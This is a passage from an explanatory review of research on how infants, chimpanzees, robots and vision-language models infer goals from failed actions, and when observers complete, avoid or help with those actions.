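Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict when a person would step in, given a robot arm's planned path and a possible goal. They then used Bayes' rule to find which goals made the actual timing probable. A second model used only where the person grasped the arm and how they first moved it, and a third combined the first two.

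The combined model located the goal more accurately than either of the other models for corrections that began within the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the arm's path. When the researchers included later corrections, it was less accurate than the model that used only position and movement. The arm was usually near the goal by then, so where people grasped it already indicated the goal. The combined model also gave timing four times the weight of position, a setting the researchers had chosen using corrections from the first 80% of the path. A system that relied less on timing near the end of the path might avoid this problem.

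Timing didn't help once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the goal. Timing is therefore useful because it lets the robot infer the goal before the person has finished showing it.

The network predicted interventions from seven features of the arm's movement, including its direction and how easily an onlooker could tell where it was going. It did better than a version that used only the efficiency of the arm's path, a measure researchers have often used to model people's decisions to intervene. People evidently respond to more than efficiency when they judge that a robot is failing.

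### Learning from videos of people failing

The robots described so far had a short list of possible goals, or of features that might matter. Videos of everyday life offer far more possibilities, but most collections researchers use to train programs show people succeeding. For *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) collected 20,338 clips from "fail" compilations on YouTube. In one, a person tries to jump off a raft and trips into the sea. Online workers marked the moment when the action stopped going as intended.

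The researchers then tested whether programs could find that moment. The table shows how often each program's answers were close enough to a moment that workers had marked.

| Source of the answer | Within 1 second | Within a quarter of a second |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 88.0% | 62.1% |
| Best program | 75.9% | 46.7% |
| Same point in every clip | 53.1% | 21.0% |
| Chance | 25.9% | 6.8% |

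The best program had first learned from a large collection of labelled actions. Its accuracy was closer to people's than to chance, but always picking the same point, without looking at the video, would have been right to within a second about half the time. Programs had particular trouble when the cause of the failure was something in the surroundings, such as ice on the ground or a bird suddenly swooping in.

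A program can find the moment of failure without knowing the goal. It could look for sudden, chaotic movement and never distinguish a failed jump from a failed dance. For *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) therefore had workers answer two questions about some 8,000 of the videos: "What was the goal in this video?" and "What went wrong?" Citing Meltzoff's work, they argued that a program needs examples of failure to learn the difference between an action and its goal.

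The researchers first trained their network, without descriptions of goals, to detect when actions went wrong and whether parts of a video belonged together in that order. They then froze the network and trained a simple decoder to turn its internal representation into a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game".

On average, the decoder's first choice for each word was right 36.3% of the time, compared with 30.0% for a network that had learned from labelled, mostly successful actions. But a decoder that used random features was right 30.4% of the time, so learning which words are common may account for much of the score. The new network got all three words right in only 3.3% of cases.

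This test also measured less than the paper's title suggests. The correct answer was the goal for the part of a video before the failure, but what went wrong for the part afterwards. A network that described a man spilling his groceries would score full marks on the later part without recognising that he was trying to carry them home.

A further experiment addressed the question more directly. Epstein and Vondrick adjusted the network's representation of the failed part in small steps until the network classified it as intentional, while keeping it consistent with the start of the video. They compare this to a word processor correcting a misspelled sentence. After the adjustment, the true goal appeared among the decoder's top five answers 1.6 percentage points more often, and the description of the failure 3.3 points less often. Both changes were in the right direction but small. The network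 also processed the whole video, so it could have inferred the goal from the opening seconds, before anything went wrong.

### What do vision-language models see?

A vision-language model takes in images or video together with text and answers in words, so a researcher can ask it what someone was trying to do. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a test of this kind for wearable devices, in which models received video, sound and other information from the wearer's surroundings and had to infer what the wearer wanted. The best model chose the right goal from a list 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When models had to generate the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time.

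The drop from 84% to 55% matters for failed attempts because someone who sees a person drop a loop has no list of possible goals to choose from. But the wearers in this test had not tried and failed to do anything, so the scores measure how well models anticipate needs from context.

*Black Swan* (2024) contains 15,469 questions about videos of failures from the Oops! test set. GPT-4o often reasoned correctly about the videos, but preconceptions about the scene sometimes led it to the wrong answer.

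In *Learning to Deny*, Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) found a widespread tendency among models to report whatever would be plausible in the scene. They paired videos of an action with videos in which the setting suggested the action but nobody performed it. Of the 20 models tested, those that scored above 85% when the action took place scored below 50% when it did not.

A model that tends to mistake failures for successes could look good at inferring goals from failed attempts. Suppose an adult tries to hang a loop on a prong but drops it to one side, and the model reports that the adult is hanging it up. This answer seems correct if a researcher has asked only about the goal, but the model may have missed the failure. A fair test has to include questions about both what the person wanted and whether they got it.

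Video models have trouble with failed attempts even when they only have to choose a label. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested four models on clips of people pretending to do things. "Pretending or trying and failing to twist something" was among the three hardest labels for all four, apparently because the movements are ambiguous. The label also covers two opposite cases, since someone who pretends to twist a lid does not want it to turn. *Let's Split Up* (2026) lists another label that combines pretending to wipe something off with failing to do so. A model can choose the correct label in these cases without working out whether the person had the goal.

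### Inferring the goal or recognising the objects?

GPT-5 named the intended outcome in Idrees and Choi's videos of failed kicks and jumps, but a football in front of a goal already suggests what the person wants to do. The objects are less helpful in Epstein and Vondrick's example, where a man heats a wine bottle with a blowtorch and people understand that he is trying to open it. A model that has read about this trick could give the same answer from memory.

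*Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (2025) reduced the role of objects by testing models on animated figures who mimed actions without them. Against a blank background, Gemini 1.5 Flash described the movement only partly correctly 54% of the time and completely incorrectly 16% of the time. A misleading background confused 24% of the model's answers. For example, the model interpreted climbing as conducting an orchestra because the figure was in a concert hall. Google has since released much newer models, so these results are a poor guide to current performance, but the method would still show whether a model relies on the movement or the setting.

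Using objects as evidence can be reasonable, since people do it too. In *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?* (2026), 18 people tried to identify actions from clips that preserved mainly the hand movements or mainly the objects. They did at least as well with the object clips as with the hand clips for every verb except "remove". Hand movements were enough to recognise stirring and washing, but not taking something or putting it down. An observer who knows what people do with prongs has a useful prior, as the calculation with the three drops showed, but a model can get a high score from that prior alone.

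In *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025) asked four models open-ended questions about 30 images. The smaller models sometimes named the right intention from the wrong visual cues, so a model can answer correctly even when it has misread the picture.

More recent models still often misperceive scenes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 wrong answers by 24 models on a general test of visual reasoning. In 94% of them, the model had misread something visible, or had missed or misread something the scene only implied. Very few came from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, assigned the causes, and the test was not specifically about failed actions. Still, a scene only implies an unreached goal, so such goals are a likely source of errors.

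Researchers could adapt the control groups from the infant experiments to measure how much a model learns from a failed attempt. They would first show the model a still picture of the loop and prong and ask what someone might do with them, which is roughly equivalent to Meltzoff's baseline condition. Only an improvement after the model sees the failed attempts would be evidence that it had used them.

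A stricter version would use the test proposed earlier for infants, in which beads meant for a red cup hit a blue one. A model could not choose between the cups just by knowing what cups are for. Having people watch the same clips and answer the same questions would help measure how much of the goal can be inferred from the video.

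## When should a failure be completed and when avoided?

In the earlier calculation, the three dropped loops landed 2 cm to the left of the prong, 2 cm to the right and directly below it, which made the prong the likely goal. An observer who inferred this would release the loop at 0 cm on the ruler. One who instead avoided every horizontal position that had failed would rule out 0 cm, because the adult dropped the third loop there. That would be a mistake, since the adult had the right position and only let go too low.

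### What exactly failed?

The second observer went wrong by describing each failure with a single number. Suppose the adult released the first two loops at the right height and the third 3 cm too low. If the observer also records height, the failures become three points on a plane, and none of them is the correct point.

Recording height as well as horizontal position makes a large difference, even if nothing else changes. MultiDonut chooses where to search from a wide bell curve with a hole at each failure. If the holes are 0.5 cm wide and the robot records only horizontal position, the robot never tries 0 cm and most often tries about 1 cm to either side. If it also records height, the probability density at the right point is about four fifths of the maximum.

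An observer could also describe the failure as letting go of the loop when it was not over the prong. Avoiding that would always lead to success, but only someone who already knew the goal would describe the failure that way.

Even a good description of a failure is little help in deciding what to do instead when there are many alternatives. If the adult could have released the loop anywhere along 40 cm, ruling out half a centimetre on each side of the three failed positions leaves 37 cm to search. If there were only two places to release it, ruling out one would be enough to identify the right one.

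### Searching nearby assumes the person was almost right

The Donut method and MultiDonut avoid this problem by combining the two readings. They avoid repeating each failure but assume that success lies close to it. A robot that only avoided failures would have no reason to prefer a position 1 cm from the prong to one 15 cm away.

The assumption suits an unsteady hand, but it breaks down in at least three situations:

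- The plan is wrong. If an adult presses the loop flat against the screen and expects it to stick, a robot that searches nearby will press a little harder or a little higher, and the loop will still fall.
- The tool is wrong. Horner and Whiten (2007), in *Learning From Others’ Mistakes?*, describe chimpanzees that tried to push food out of a tube with sticks too short to reach it. No change of angle or force would have helped.
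- The attempt is dangerous. If someone burns their fingers on the handle of a pan, gripping it slightly further along is likely to burn them too.

The goal may be obvious in all three, so an observer can adopt it and still avoid the failed method. Horner and Whiten cite an experiment in which chimpanzees watched another chimpanzee fail to open a food container by one of two methods. The observers were then more likely to try the other method. They presumably wanted the food already, so they didn't need to infer a goal from the failure.

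Williamson, Meltzoff and Markman (2008) suggest that the 18-month-olds in Meltzoff's original experiment may likewise have kept the adult's goal and used their own means. How much of the adult's method they rejected again depends on how that method is described. For example, a child who separates the dumbbell pulls outward, as the adult did, and changes only the grip.

### Learning from a corrected mistake

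When someone makes a mistake and then corrects it, an observer sees the goal and can compare the failed attempt with the successful one. Want and Harris (2001), in *Learning from other people's mistakes*, tested whether young children benefit from this comparison. In their first study, 68 children aged 2 and 3 had to use a tool to solve a problem. All the children who saw only the correct solution solved at least part of the problem. After seeing an incorrect solution followed by the correct one, most 3-year-olds solved the whole problem, but 2-year-olds solved only part. A second study, with 100 children and a different task, found the same age difference.

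Horner and Whiten describe one of the tasks, in which a child has to push a reward out of a transparent tube with a stick. The tube has a trap in its floor, and pushing from the wrong end sends the reward into it. Three-year-olds who had seen an adult trap the reward and then retrieve it did better over the next ten trials than those who had seen only the retrieval.

However, a child could get the reward more simply by switching ends every time, because Want and Harris turned the tube round after each trial, so the correct end alternated. Seeing the adult fail at one end and succeed at the other may have given children that idea.

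Horner and Whiten removed this shortcut by putting the trap in the middle and randomly placing the reward on either side of it. They tested thirty children aged 3 and 4, ten for each type of demonstration. The median success rate was 55% for children who saw both the mistake and the solution and 50% for those who saw only the solution. Neither group did significantly better than chance. Four children always used the left-hand end, which had been correct in the first demonstration.

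Children who conclude that the right-hand end is wrong will fail whenever the reward changes sides, while those who conclude that the end nearest the reward is wrong will succeed every time. The adult clearly labelled each mistake with "uhh ooh!" and each success with "yay!", but the children apparently had trouble working out what the labels applied to.

Horner and Whiten also tested nine 5- and 6-year-olds, but the children's median success rate was 90% with every demonstration, which left little room for seeing mistakes to help. Among the chimpanzees, three saw both mistakes and solutions, and three saw only solutions. One chimpanzee in each group did better than chance, but only after at least 80 trials. Chimpanzees that work on the problem alone take about as long, so the demonstrations don't seem to have helped, though groups of three are too small to reveal a modest benefit.

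The evidence that 3-year-olds learn from a corrected mistake is therefore weaker for the tube than it first appeared. Want and Harris also report that 3-year-olds who saw an incorrect action contrasted with a correct one chose the more effective action. Children may be able to use such a contrast when they can easily see why one action was wrong.

### Is it me or the toy?

Knowing what caused a failure helps in deciding whether to try again or try something else. *16-Month-Olds Rationally Infer Causes of Failed Actions* (Gweon and Schulz, 2011) tested whether infants can work out the cause, in an experiment later adapted for dogs and gates. An adult pressed a button on a green toy and it played music. The infant then received either the same toy or a yellow one. Neither toy worked for the infant. A red toy sat out of reach on a cloth that the infant could pull.

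An infant who blamed themselves for the failure could hand the toy to a parent, and one who blamed the toy could reach for the red one. Infants with the green toy more often turned to the parent, while infants with the yellow toy more often reached for the red one. But infants with the green toy may instead have thought it had broken and wanted the parent to fix it, or they may have been less interested in a new toy because they already had the adult's toy.

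In a second experiment, every infant therefore saw the same green toy work twice and fail twice before receiving it. Only the pattern of successes and failures differed. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| What the infant saw before trying the toy | Turned to the parent first | Went for the red toy first |
|---|---|---|
| The green toy works, and the infant gets it | 9 | 5 |
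| The green toy works, and the infant gets a yellow one | 3 | 11 |
| One adult succeeds twice and fails twice | 6 | 13 |
| Two adults each succeed once and fail once | 5 | 12 |
| One adult succeeds twice, and the other fails twice | 13 | 6 |

Most infants looked for help only in the condition where success had depended on which adult pressed the button. The toy had worked equally often in all three conditions of this second experiment, so the difference was not due to infants giving up on a toy that failed more often.

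This result suggests that 16-month-olds can use failures to decide what to change. If the person is at fault, the action is still worth completing with someone else's help. If the toy is at fault, it makes sense to avoid that toy and try the same action on another. The infants already knew that the goal was to hear music, so unlike Meltzoff's infants, they did not have to infer it.

### How long to keep trying

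An observer who adopts the right goal can still waste effort on an impossible task. *Infants rationally decide when and how to deploy effort* (Lucca, Horton and Sommerville, 2020) examines how 18-month-olds decide whether to persist. *A New Look at Infant Problem-Solving* (Solby, Radovanovic and Sommerville, 2021) describes that study's procedure and reanalyses its videos.

The 96 infants watched an adult pull a rope attached to a transparent box with a toy inside. For one group, the box came within reach at once. For another, it moved only on the fifth pull. For the last group, the adult also pulled five times, but the box never moved. The infants then got a turn with an identical box that the researchers had secretly fixed to the table. Each infant did this three times, with a different toy each time.

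Infants who had seen the adult easily succeed tried for much less time on later turns. Those who had seen her fail tried for a relatively short time from the start, and that time also fell sharply. Only the infants who had seen her struggle and then succeed kept trying for about as long on each turn. They had seen the same amount of effort as the infants who saw her fail, so watching effort alone cannot explain their persistence. Her success also gave them a reason to think that more pulling would eventually work.

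Seeing an adult fail therefore seems to have discouraged these infants, whereas Meltzoff's 18-month-olds readily completed what the adult had failed to do. A likely reason is that Meltzoff's children could see what to change. A child who sees a hand slip off a dumbbell can grip harder, but if an adult pulls a rope properly and the box stays still, the child sees no mistake to correct. Meltzoff's children could also succeed when they tried, but the other infants could not have moved the fixed box by pulling.

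If infants treated the adult's pull as a method to avoid, those who saw it fail should have pulled differently. To check this, Solby and colleagues used software to track the rope handle during the first 20 seconds of each turn. On average, infants moved it about 15 cm sideways and 12 cm up or down from where a straight pull like the adult's would have put it. These distances were about the same whether she had succeeded or failed. Her failure seems to have affected how long they tried but not how they pulled. But an infant on a parent's lap has few other ways to use a rope, so the infants had little chance to avoid her method.

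### Robots that learn from both successes and failures

A robot can also compare failures with successes to find out which part of a movement to change. Hertel and Ahmadzadeh do this by choosing the path X with the lowest total cost:

J(X) = J_s(X) − w × J_f(X) + J_R(X)

J_s measures the squared distance from the average successful demonstration, and J_f the squared distance from the average failed one, each scaled by how much the demonstrations vary. J_R penalises paths that are long or uneven. The minus sign rewards the robot for moving away from the failures.

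The weight w is the distance between the average success and the average failure at each moment. Where the two coincide, w is zero and the failure has no effect. If a robot saw one successful hanging of the loop alongside the three drops, it would do little to avoid the lift common to all four attempts and would mainly change the end of the movement.

In the formula, the reward for avoiding a failure grows with the square of the distance from it, so on its own it would push the path away without limit. The successful demonstrations, the penalty for long paths and the points that the user requires the path to pass through limit this distance.

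In one test, a person gave a robot two demonstrations that avoided an obstacle and two that hit it. The robot could not detect the obstacle. When it used only the successes, it took a path between them and hit the obstacle, but when it also used the failures, it went around the obstacle. Using failures this way works reliably only if the failed demonstrations cover the obstacle's edges.

In a simulated drawer-closing task, three demonstrations failed because the movement drifted upwards at the end, and one succeeded. The method produced a working path from these four. Another method, which could reduce the weight of failures but not make it negative, needed two more successful demonstrations.

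Failures can also show a robot which situations it must get out of. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people set up failures on purpose and then film the corrections from their own viewpoint as they made them. A person could record about 517 of these corrections an hour, compared with 49 when controlling a robot remotely.

Because a human hand moves differently from a robot's gripper, the robot learns from the hand's movements only how large the remaining correction is and how it unfolds over time. The researchers call this "corrective intent", but it contains neither a direction nor a goal, so it is not an intention in the psychological sense. The robot learns the direction and the contact with objects from corrections performed on the robot itself. A separate part of the program, the recovery gate, estimates whether the robot currently needs to correct anything.

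The researchers tested robots on putting a brush in a cup, sweeping a table, placing a disk and stacking cubes. For each training method, they ran 20 attempts per task from a normal start and 20 from a failed one. The table shows average success rates.

| Training data for each task | Normal start | Failed start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, 300 human corrections | 42.5% | 8.8% |
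| 50 robot successes, 50 robot corrections | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| All three, combined directly | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| All three, with EgoRecovery | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Discarding every failure would have left the robots unable to recover when something went wrong, since those that had learned only from successes never did. Human corrections helped little on their own but considerably once the robot had some corrections of its own. The methods in the last two rows used the same data. From failed starts, they succeeded 57 and 68 times out of 80, which favours EgoRecovery but leaves the size of its advantage uncertain.

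When Ge and colleagues left the correction signal on all the time instead of using the recovery gate, success from a normal start fell from 80% to 70%. A robot evidently has to recognise when it is failing as well as know how to recover. They tested only failures similar to those in the training data, so the robots might not recover from a new kind of mistake.

### Conditions for completing or avoiding

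Completing the act makes most sense when the demonstrator seems to have a sound plan but execute it poorly, and the observer can recognise the result. Misses on different sides of one spot are a good sign of this. The observer must also be more likely to succeed than the demonstrator, because of a steadier hand, more strength or the absence of whatever got in the way.

Avoidance is most useful when someone reliably identifies the failure, the observer can tell which feature caused it, and few alternatives remain. The tube has only two ends, so a child who understands why one is wrong knows to use the other. A successful example helps even when there are many alternatives, because it shows where the movement went wrong and where to go instead.

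If the plan or tool is at fault, an observer should usually keep the goal and change the method. How much to change it should also depend on how much harm another failure would do. A robot can try dropping a plastic loop 1 cm from the previous spot, since another miss would do almost no harm. But after seeing someone burned by a pan, it should keep well away from the hot metal, even if it isn't sure which part caused the burn.

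## When do toddlers and robots help someone who is failing?

A man hanging towels on a line drops a clothespin and stretches for it but can't reach it. An observer could pick it up and peg the towel, much as Meltzoff's infants completed the acts they had seen fail, or hand the clothespin back so that the man can peg the towel himself. Both responses depend on inferring his goal, but only the second is clearly meant to help him.

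Helping requires more than goal inference. In *A construct divided*, Dunfield (2014) lists three requirements: recognising that someone has a problem, working out its cause, and wanting to help them overcome it. The cause matters because the useful action often differs from the one the person is attempting. If someone carrying a stack of magazines keeps bumping into a closed cabinet, a helper should open the door.

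*Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* describes the motive to help in terms close to those of inverse planning. An action's utility is its reward minus its cost. Someone who opens a door to walk through it increases their own utility directly. A helper who opens it for someone else finds it rewarding to increase that person's utility, by making the action less costly or more rewarding. The helper's goal therefore includes the other person's goal.

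### Dropped markers and closed cabinets

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months in ten situations where a man had trouble doing something. Each situation had a matched control in which much the same thing happened but the man needed no help. The table gives one example of each type of problem.

| Problem | The man needs help | Control |
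|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | He accidentally drops a marker and can't reach it | He throws the marker on the floor on purpose |
| Obstacle | He tries to put magazines in a cabinet but bumps into its closed doors | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines towards the top of the cabinet |
| Wrong result | A book slips off as he tries to add it to a stack | He puts the book next to the stack |
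| Wrong means | He tries to get a dropped spoon out of a box through a small hole, unaware of a flap in the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

Each infant saw five of the ten problems and the control versions of the other five, so every comparison was between two groups of 12 infants. An infant who opens doors or picks things up only because they like to should do so equally often in both versions.

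When the man needed help, he looked only at the object for 10 seconds, then back and forth between the object and the infant for another 10. After that, he also mentioned the problem, for example by saying "My marker!" He never asked for help, and the infants got no reward or praise for helping.

In six of the ten tasks, infants did what was needed significantly more often when the man had a problem than in the control condition. These six included at least one task of each type. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once, after an average of 5.2 seconds. They gave 84% of their help in the first 10 seconds, before the man had looked at them or spoken. The other four tasks showed no significant difference, but Warneken and Tomasello could easily have missed a modest one with groups of only 12.

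The book task is the closest to Meltzoff's test, because the infant finishes an act that the adult keeps getting wrong. The spoon task demands more of the infant, who has to achieve the man's goal by a different method because reaching through the hole can't work.

### What the chimpanzees did and didn't do

Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three chimpanzees aged 3 to 4½, whom people had raised from birth. A caretaker the chimpanzees knew well played the person in difficulty. In the reaching tasks, each chimpanzee had 13 chances to fetch an object the caretaker wanted and 13 to fetch one she didn't. Alex fetched 5 wanted objects and 0 unwanted ones, Alexandra 10 and 3, and Annet 9 and 0.

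The chimpanzees did not reliably help with obstacles, wrong results or wrong means. Warneken and Tomasello tried two more tasks of these types, with a more obvious problem and more time to respond, and the chimpanzees still didn't help. The researchers suggest that an outstretched arm makes both the goal and the solution easy to see, while the other problems take more interpretation.

The chimpanzees' past may also have mattered. People had rewarded them for handing over objects they were already holding, though not for fetching objects that were out of someone's reach. The chimpanzees could have extended this habit to helping someone who was reaching for an object, but it would not have applied to cabinets.

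A later study gives some evidence that chimpanzees can understand obstacles. In *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children* (2007), Warneken, Hare and colleagues found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar person as often as human infants did, with or without a reward. Chimpanzees also helped each other. When one was struggling with a door that a chain held shut, another released the chain, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Study videos*. The helpers had recently learned the skill this required. The three chimpanzees in the earlier study may therefore have understood some of the problems but not known what to do about them.

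### Why 14-month-olds help less

In *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) repeated the six successful tasks with 24 younger infants, aged 14 months. Eighteen helped at least once, but on average the infants helped in only 28% of the trials in which the man had a problem, and in 39% of those that involved reaching. They handed over clothespins, markers and paper balls significantly more often when he needed them. Their helping with the books, the cabinet and the spoon did not differ significantly from the controls.

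The clothespin result is less secure than the other two. Warneken and Tomasello used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, because they had predicted more help when the man needed it. With the usual two-tailed test, the clothespin result would have a p-value of about .09 and would not be significant.

Infants of this age may find it harder to tell that someone wants to put an object away than that he wants to get one. They may also understand the goal but not know how to reach it. Before the spoon task, a second experimenter had let each infant open the flap to get a toy. Some infants still looked and reached through the hole during the task, as the man had. They evidently joined his search for the spoon but did not find a better method. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* proposes that this step from a goal to a way of reaching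 it, called *means-inference*, explains why infants help in some situations and not others.

A simpler possibility is that 14-month-olds treat an outstretched hand as a request. Warneken and Tomasello give three reasons to doubt this. The infants gave 71% of their help before the man looked at them, whereas people who ask for something usually make eye contact or speak. The infants mostly passed him the object directly, instead of keeping it until he reached for it again. He also didn't hold his hand palm up, as people do when they ask for things, and in the paper-ball task he was reaching with tongs.

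These are good reasons to think the infants were not responding to a familiar gesture, but they may still need to see a reach in progress. *Is young children’s helping affected by helpees’ need?* describes an experiment in which an actor first reached for the object she wanted and later needed help. Children aged 24 months used the earlier reach to choose what to give her, but 14-month-olds handed over only what she was reaching for at that moment. If infants do need to see the reach, they use goals in a much more limited way when helping than Meltzoff's test requires.

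### Why would an infant bother?

The controls show that infants don't help just because they enjoy handling the objects, and other evidence supports this. *The roots of human altruism* (2009) reports that rewards make infants less inclined to help. In a study of 24-month-olds that Kenward and Gredebäck cite, children's physiological arousal rose when they saw someone in need and fell whether they or someone else helped. Children who only wanted to take part should have been less satisfied when someone else helped.

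However, infants may enjoy the company more than the activity. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* found that children aged about 18 months helped no more when the other person needed it more. It also points out that most experimenters first play with the infants and get them used to handing things over. In Warneken and Tomasello's study of 14-month-olds, this warm-up lasted about 10 minutes. When other researchers left it out, infants helped far less.

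That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that infants help whenever they see an unfulfilled goal. But shyness could also explain it, since an infant who wants to help may not approach a stranger. A wish for company doesn't explain why infants given the same warm-up helped more when the man dropped the marker than when he threw it. They must have used some information about his goal to decide when to join in.

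Infants might also adopt the other person's goal. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, suggest that toddlers think of other people's goals in the same format as their own. On this view, a toddler who sees a man trying to get books onto a stack sees the stacking as worth doing, and doesn't need to consider whose wish it is. Psychologists call it goal contagion when seeing someone pursue a goal automatically prompts the observer to pursue it too.

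Goal contagion could explain the book task, where the infant finishes the stack. It explains the marker task less well, because an infant who had adopted the man's goal of having the marker should keep it. In only a quarter of cases, the 14-month-olds held on to the object before offering it. But an infant could instead have adopted the goal of getting the marker back into the man's hand, which leads to the same action as wanting to help him.

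The difference would be easier to see if the child could reach the goal without the adult. Suppose each of them is building a tower of rings, and the adult's last ring rolls over to the child. A child who has adopted the goal of finishing a tower can put the ring on either tower, while a child who wants to help should return it or put it on the adult's tower. The experiment would also need a control in which the adult's tower is already finished, since children often hand things to adults for fun.

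### Lifting a ball over a barrier

In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, Kenward and Gredebäck (2013) asked whether infants would help something without a human body. They wanted to test a theory that people help because seeing an action activates their own plan for the same movement, which lets them share the other person's experience. This can't happen if the one in difficulty has no limbs.

Sixty 17-month-olds watched a yellow ball with fabric eyes. A hidden experimenter moved it with a magnet under the table. A row of three blocks separated it from a larger pink ball. The yellow ball travelled along the row, then knocked repeatedly into the middle block. For half of the infants, the two outer blocks were missing, so the ball could have gone around. The yellow ball made the same movements for both groups, and the infants could then reach it.

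Infants moved the ball past the barrier in 15% of trials when the barrier was complete and in 5% when it wasn't. They handled the ball about equally often in both conditions, so general interest in it doesn't explain the difference.

The effect is small, though. With the complete barrier, 12 of the 30 infants moved the ball past it at least once, compared with 7 of 30 in the control, which is not a reliable difference on its own. The difference in the percentage of trials was significant (p = .039), but Kenward and Gredebäck acknowledge that lifting a ball over three blocks may be more fun than moving it past one. The parents, who held the infants on their laps, also knew the study was about helping, but they didn't know there were two conditions and could not easily have steered the infants' hands.

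The control was also imperfect. When 14 adults watched films of both versions, all said they would help the ball past the complete barrier, but 57% said they would help it in the control too. If some infants also saw an attempt to cross in the control, the true effect of seeing a blocked goal could be larger than 10 percentage points.

Kenward and Gredebäck consider goal contagion as a rival explanation. They argue that infants who had adopted the ball's goal should have imitated its knocking, especially in the control, where the ball had no obvious unfinished action. Infants imitated the knocking in only 6% of trials in each condition. This is stronger evidence against simple copying than against goal contagion, because an infant who had adopted the goal of crossing would lift the ball over, as a helper would.

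The experiment therefore shows that infants sometimes complete a goal for something that doesn't look or move like a person. The 15-month-olds who learned from an orangutan-like object did the same. The experiment is weaker evidence about why infants do this. They helped much less than in the experiments with an adult, so a human body may still matter a lot.

### Do infants prefer those who help?

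Some researchers have looked for the origins of helping in how younger infants judge helpers. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes a 2007 experiment in which a puppet tried to climb a steep hill and failed. One puppet then pushed it up, and another pushed it down. Infants aged 6 and 10 months tended to reach for the helper when offered both. The climber bounced at the top of the hill, and critics replied that infants liked whichever puppet had appeared when it bounced.

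Attempts to repeat the result have gone badly. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone had detailed advice from Hamlin for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance. A much larger, preregistered test, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, followed in late 2024. It involved 1,018 infants aged 5½ to 10½ months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and the analysis included 567 of them.

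Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper. Others saw characters push an inanimate object up or down the hill, and 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50% or from the other.

This is strong evidence that infants under 11 months do not show a sizeable preference for helpers in the hill test. It is much weaker evidence about whether they understand a failed climb. An infant may know that the climber wants to reach the top but not care who helped, or may care but reach for the puppet that looks more interesting. The study also doesn't conflict with Warneken and Tomasello's findings, because their infants were older and had to act rather than choose between two characters.

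In an argument about how helping develops, Dunfield cites infants' preference for helpful characters as evidence that, within the first year or so, they understand both an unfinished goal and what would help someone reach it. If infants don't reliably prefer the helper, the argument is weaker and needs evidence from other tests.

Infants may prefer helpers in other situations. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), 11-month-olds watched puppets that either returned a lost ball to its owner or took it away. The infants looked more at the puppet that had always returned the ball, though looking at a helper is very different from helping. When a puppet behaved out of character in one of five scenes, the infants no longer showed a reliable preference. Woo and colleagues note that meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, still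 find an overall preference for helpful characters.

### From a failed action to an offer of help

A robot assistant has to meet Dunfield's three requirements too, though its designers supply the motive. It has to notice that an action is failing, infer the goal, identify the obstacle and find a way it can help.

Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, tested whether Leonardo, a small furry robot built at MIT, could help someone who was failing because of a mistaken belief. A person put a snack in a box and left, and someone else moved the snack. The person then came back and tried to open the original box. A robot that helped with that action would have opened the wrong box. Leonardo kept a separate record of what each person had been able to see, so it could infer that the person wanted the snack and was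 mistaken about where it was. It then helped them get the snack.

The man reaching for the spoon made a similar mistake, because he didn't know about the flap. In both cases the helper knows something that the person doesn't, and uses it to achieve the person's goal in a different way. Leonardo recognised people's actions by comparing them with actions it could perform itself, much as HAMMER does, so it could help only with activities that its designers had prepared it for.

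*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) describes a broader test. An AI agent in a simulated home watches a human-like character complete a household task once, such as setting a table. The two then do the same task together in a different home, where the objects are in new places. The agent can't repeat the movements it saw, so it has to work out the goal and find its own way to help. The researchers measured how much faster the character finished with help, and also tested agents with real people. But the test doesn't show whether an agent can recognise a goal from a failed attempt, because the character succeeds in the demonstration.

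In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016) tested when a robot should step in. Eighteen people worked on tabletop tasks with a robot that helped either when they asked, when it detected that they needed help, or whenever it could. People worked most smoothly with the robot that helped whenever it could, and rated it highly. However, they preferred asking for help to having the robot step in only when it detected that they needed it.

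That preference is a problem for a robot modelled on toddlers, who help when someone is struggling. A robot that waits for a problem may arrive after the person has begun to solve it, or may make them feel watched. The study had only 18 participants, so it can't show how common the preference is, and someone who is physically unable to finish a task might feel differently.

The utility account of helping suggests how a robot could choose between acting, asking and waiting. In an invented example, a person with full arms bumps into a cabinet. If they want to put something inside, opening the door saves them 10 seconds. If they don't, the open door gets in their way and delays them by 20 seconds. Asking takes 2 seconds, and the robot then opens the door only if they say yes. The table shows the average number of seconds each choice saves.

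| Probability that the person wants the door open | Open it | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | −5 | 3 | 0 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

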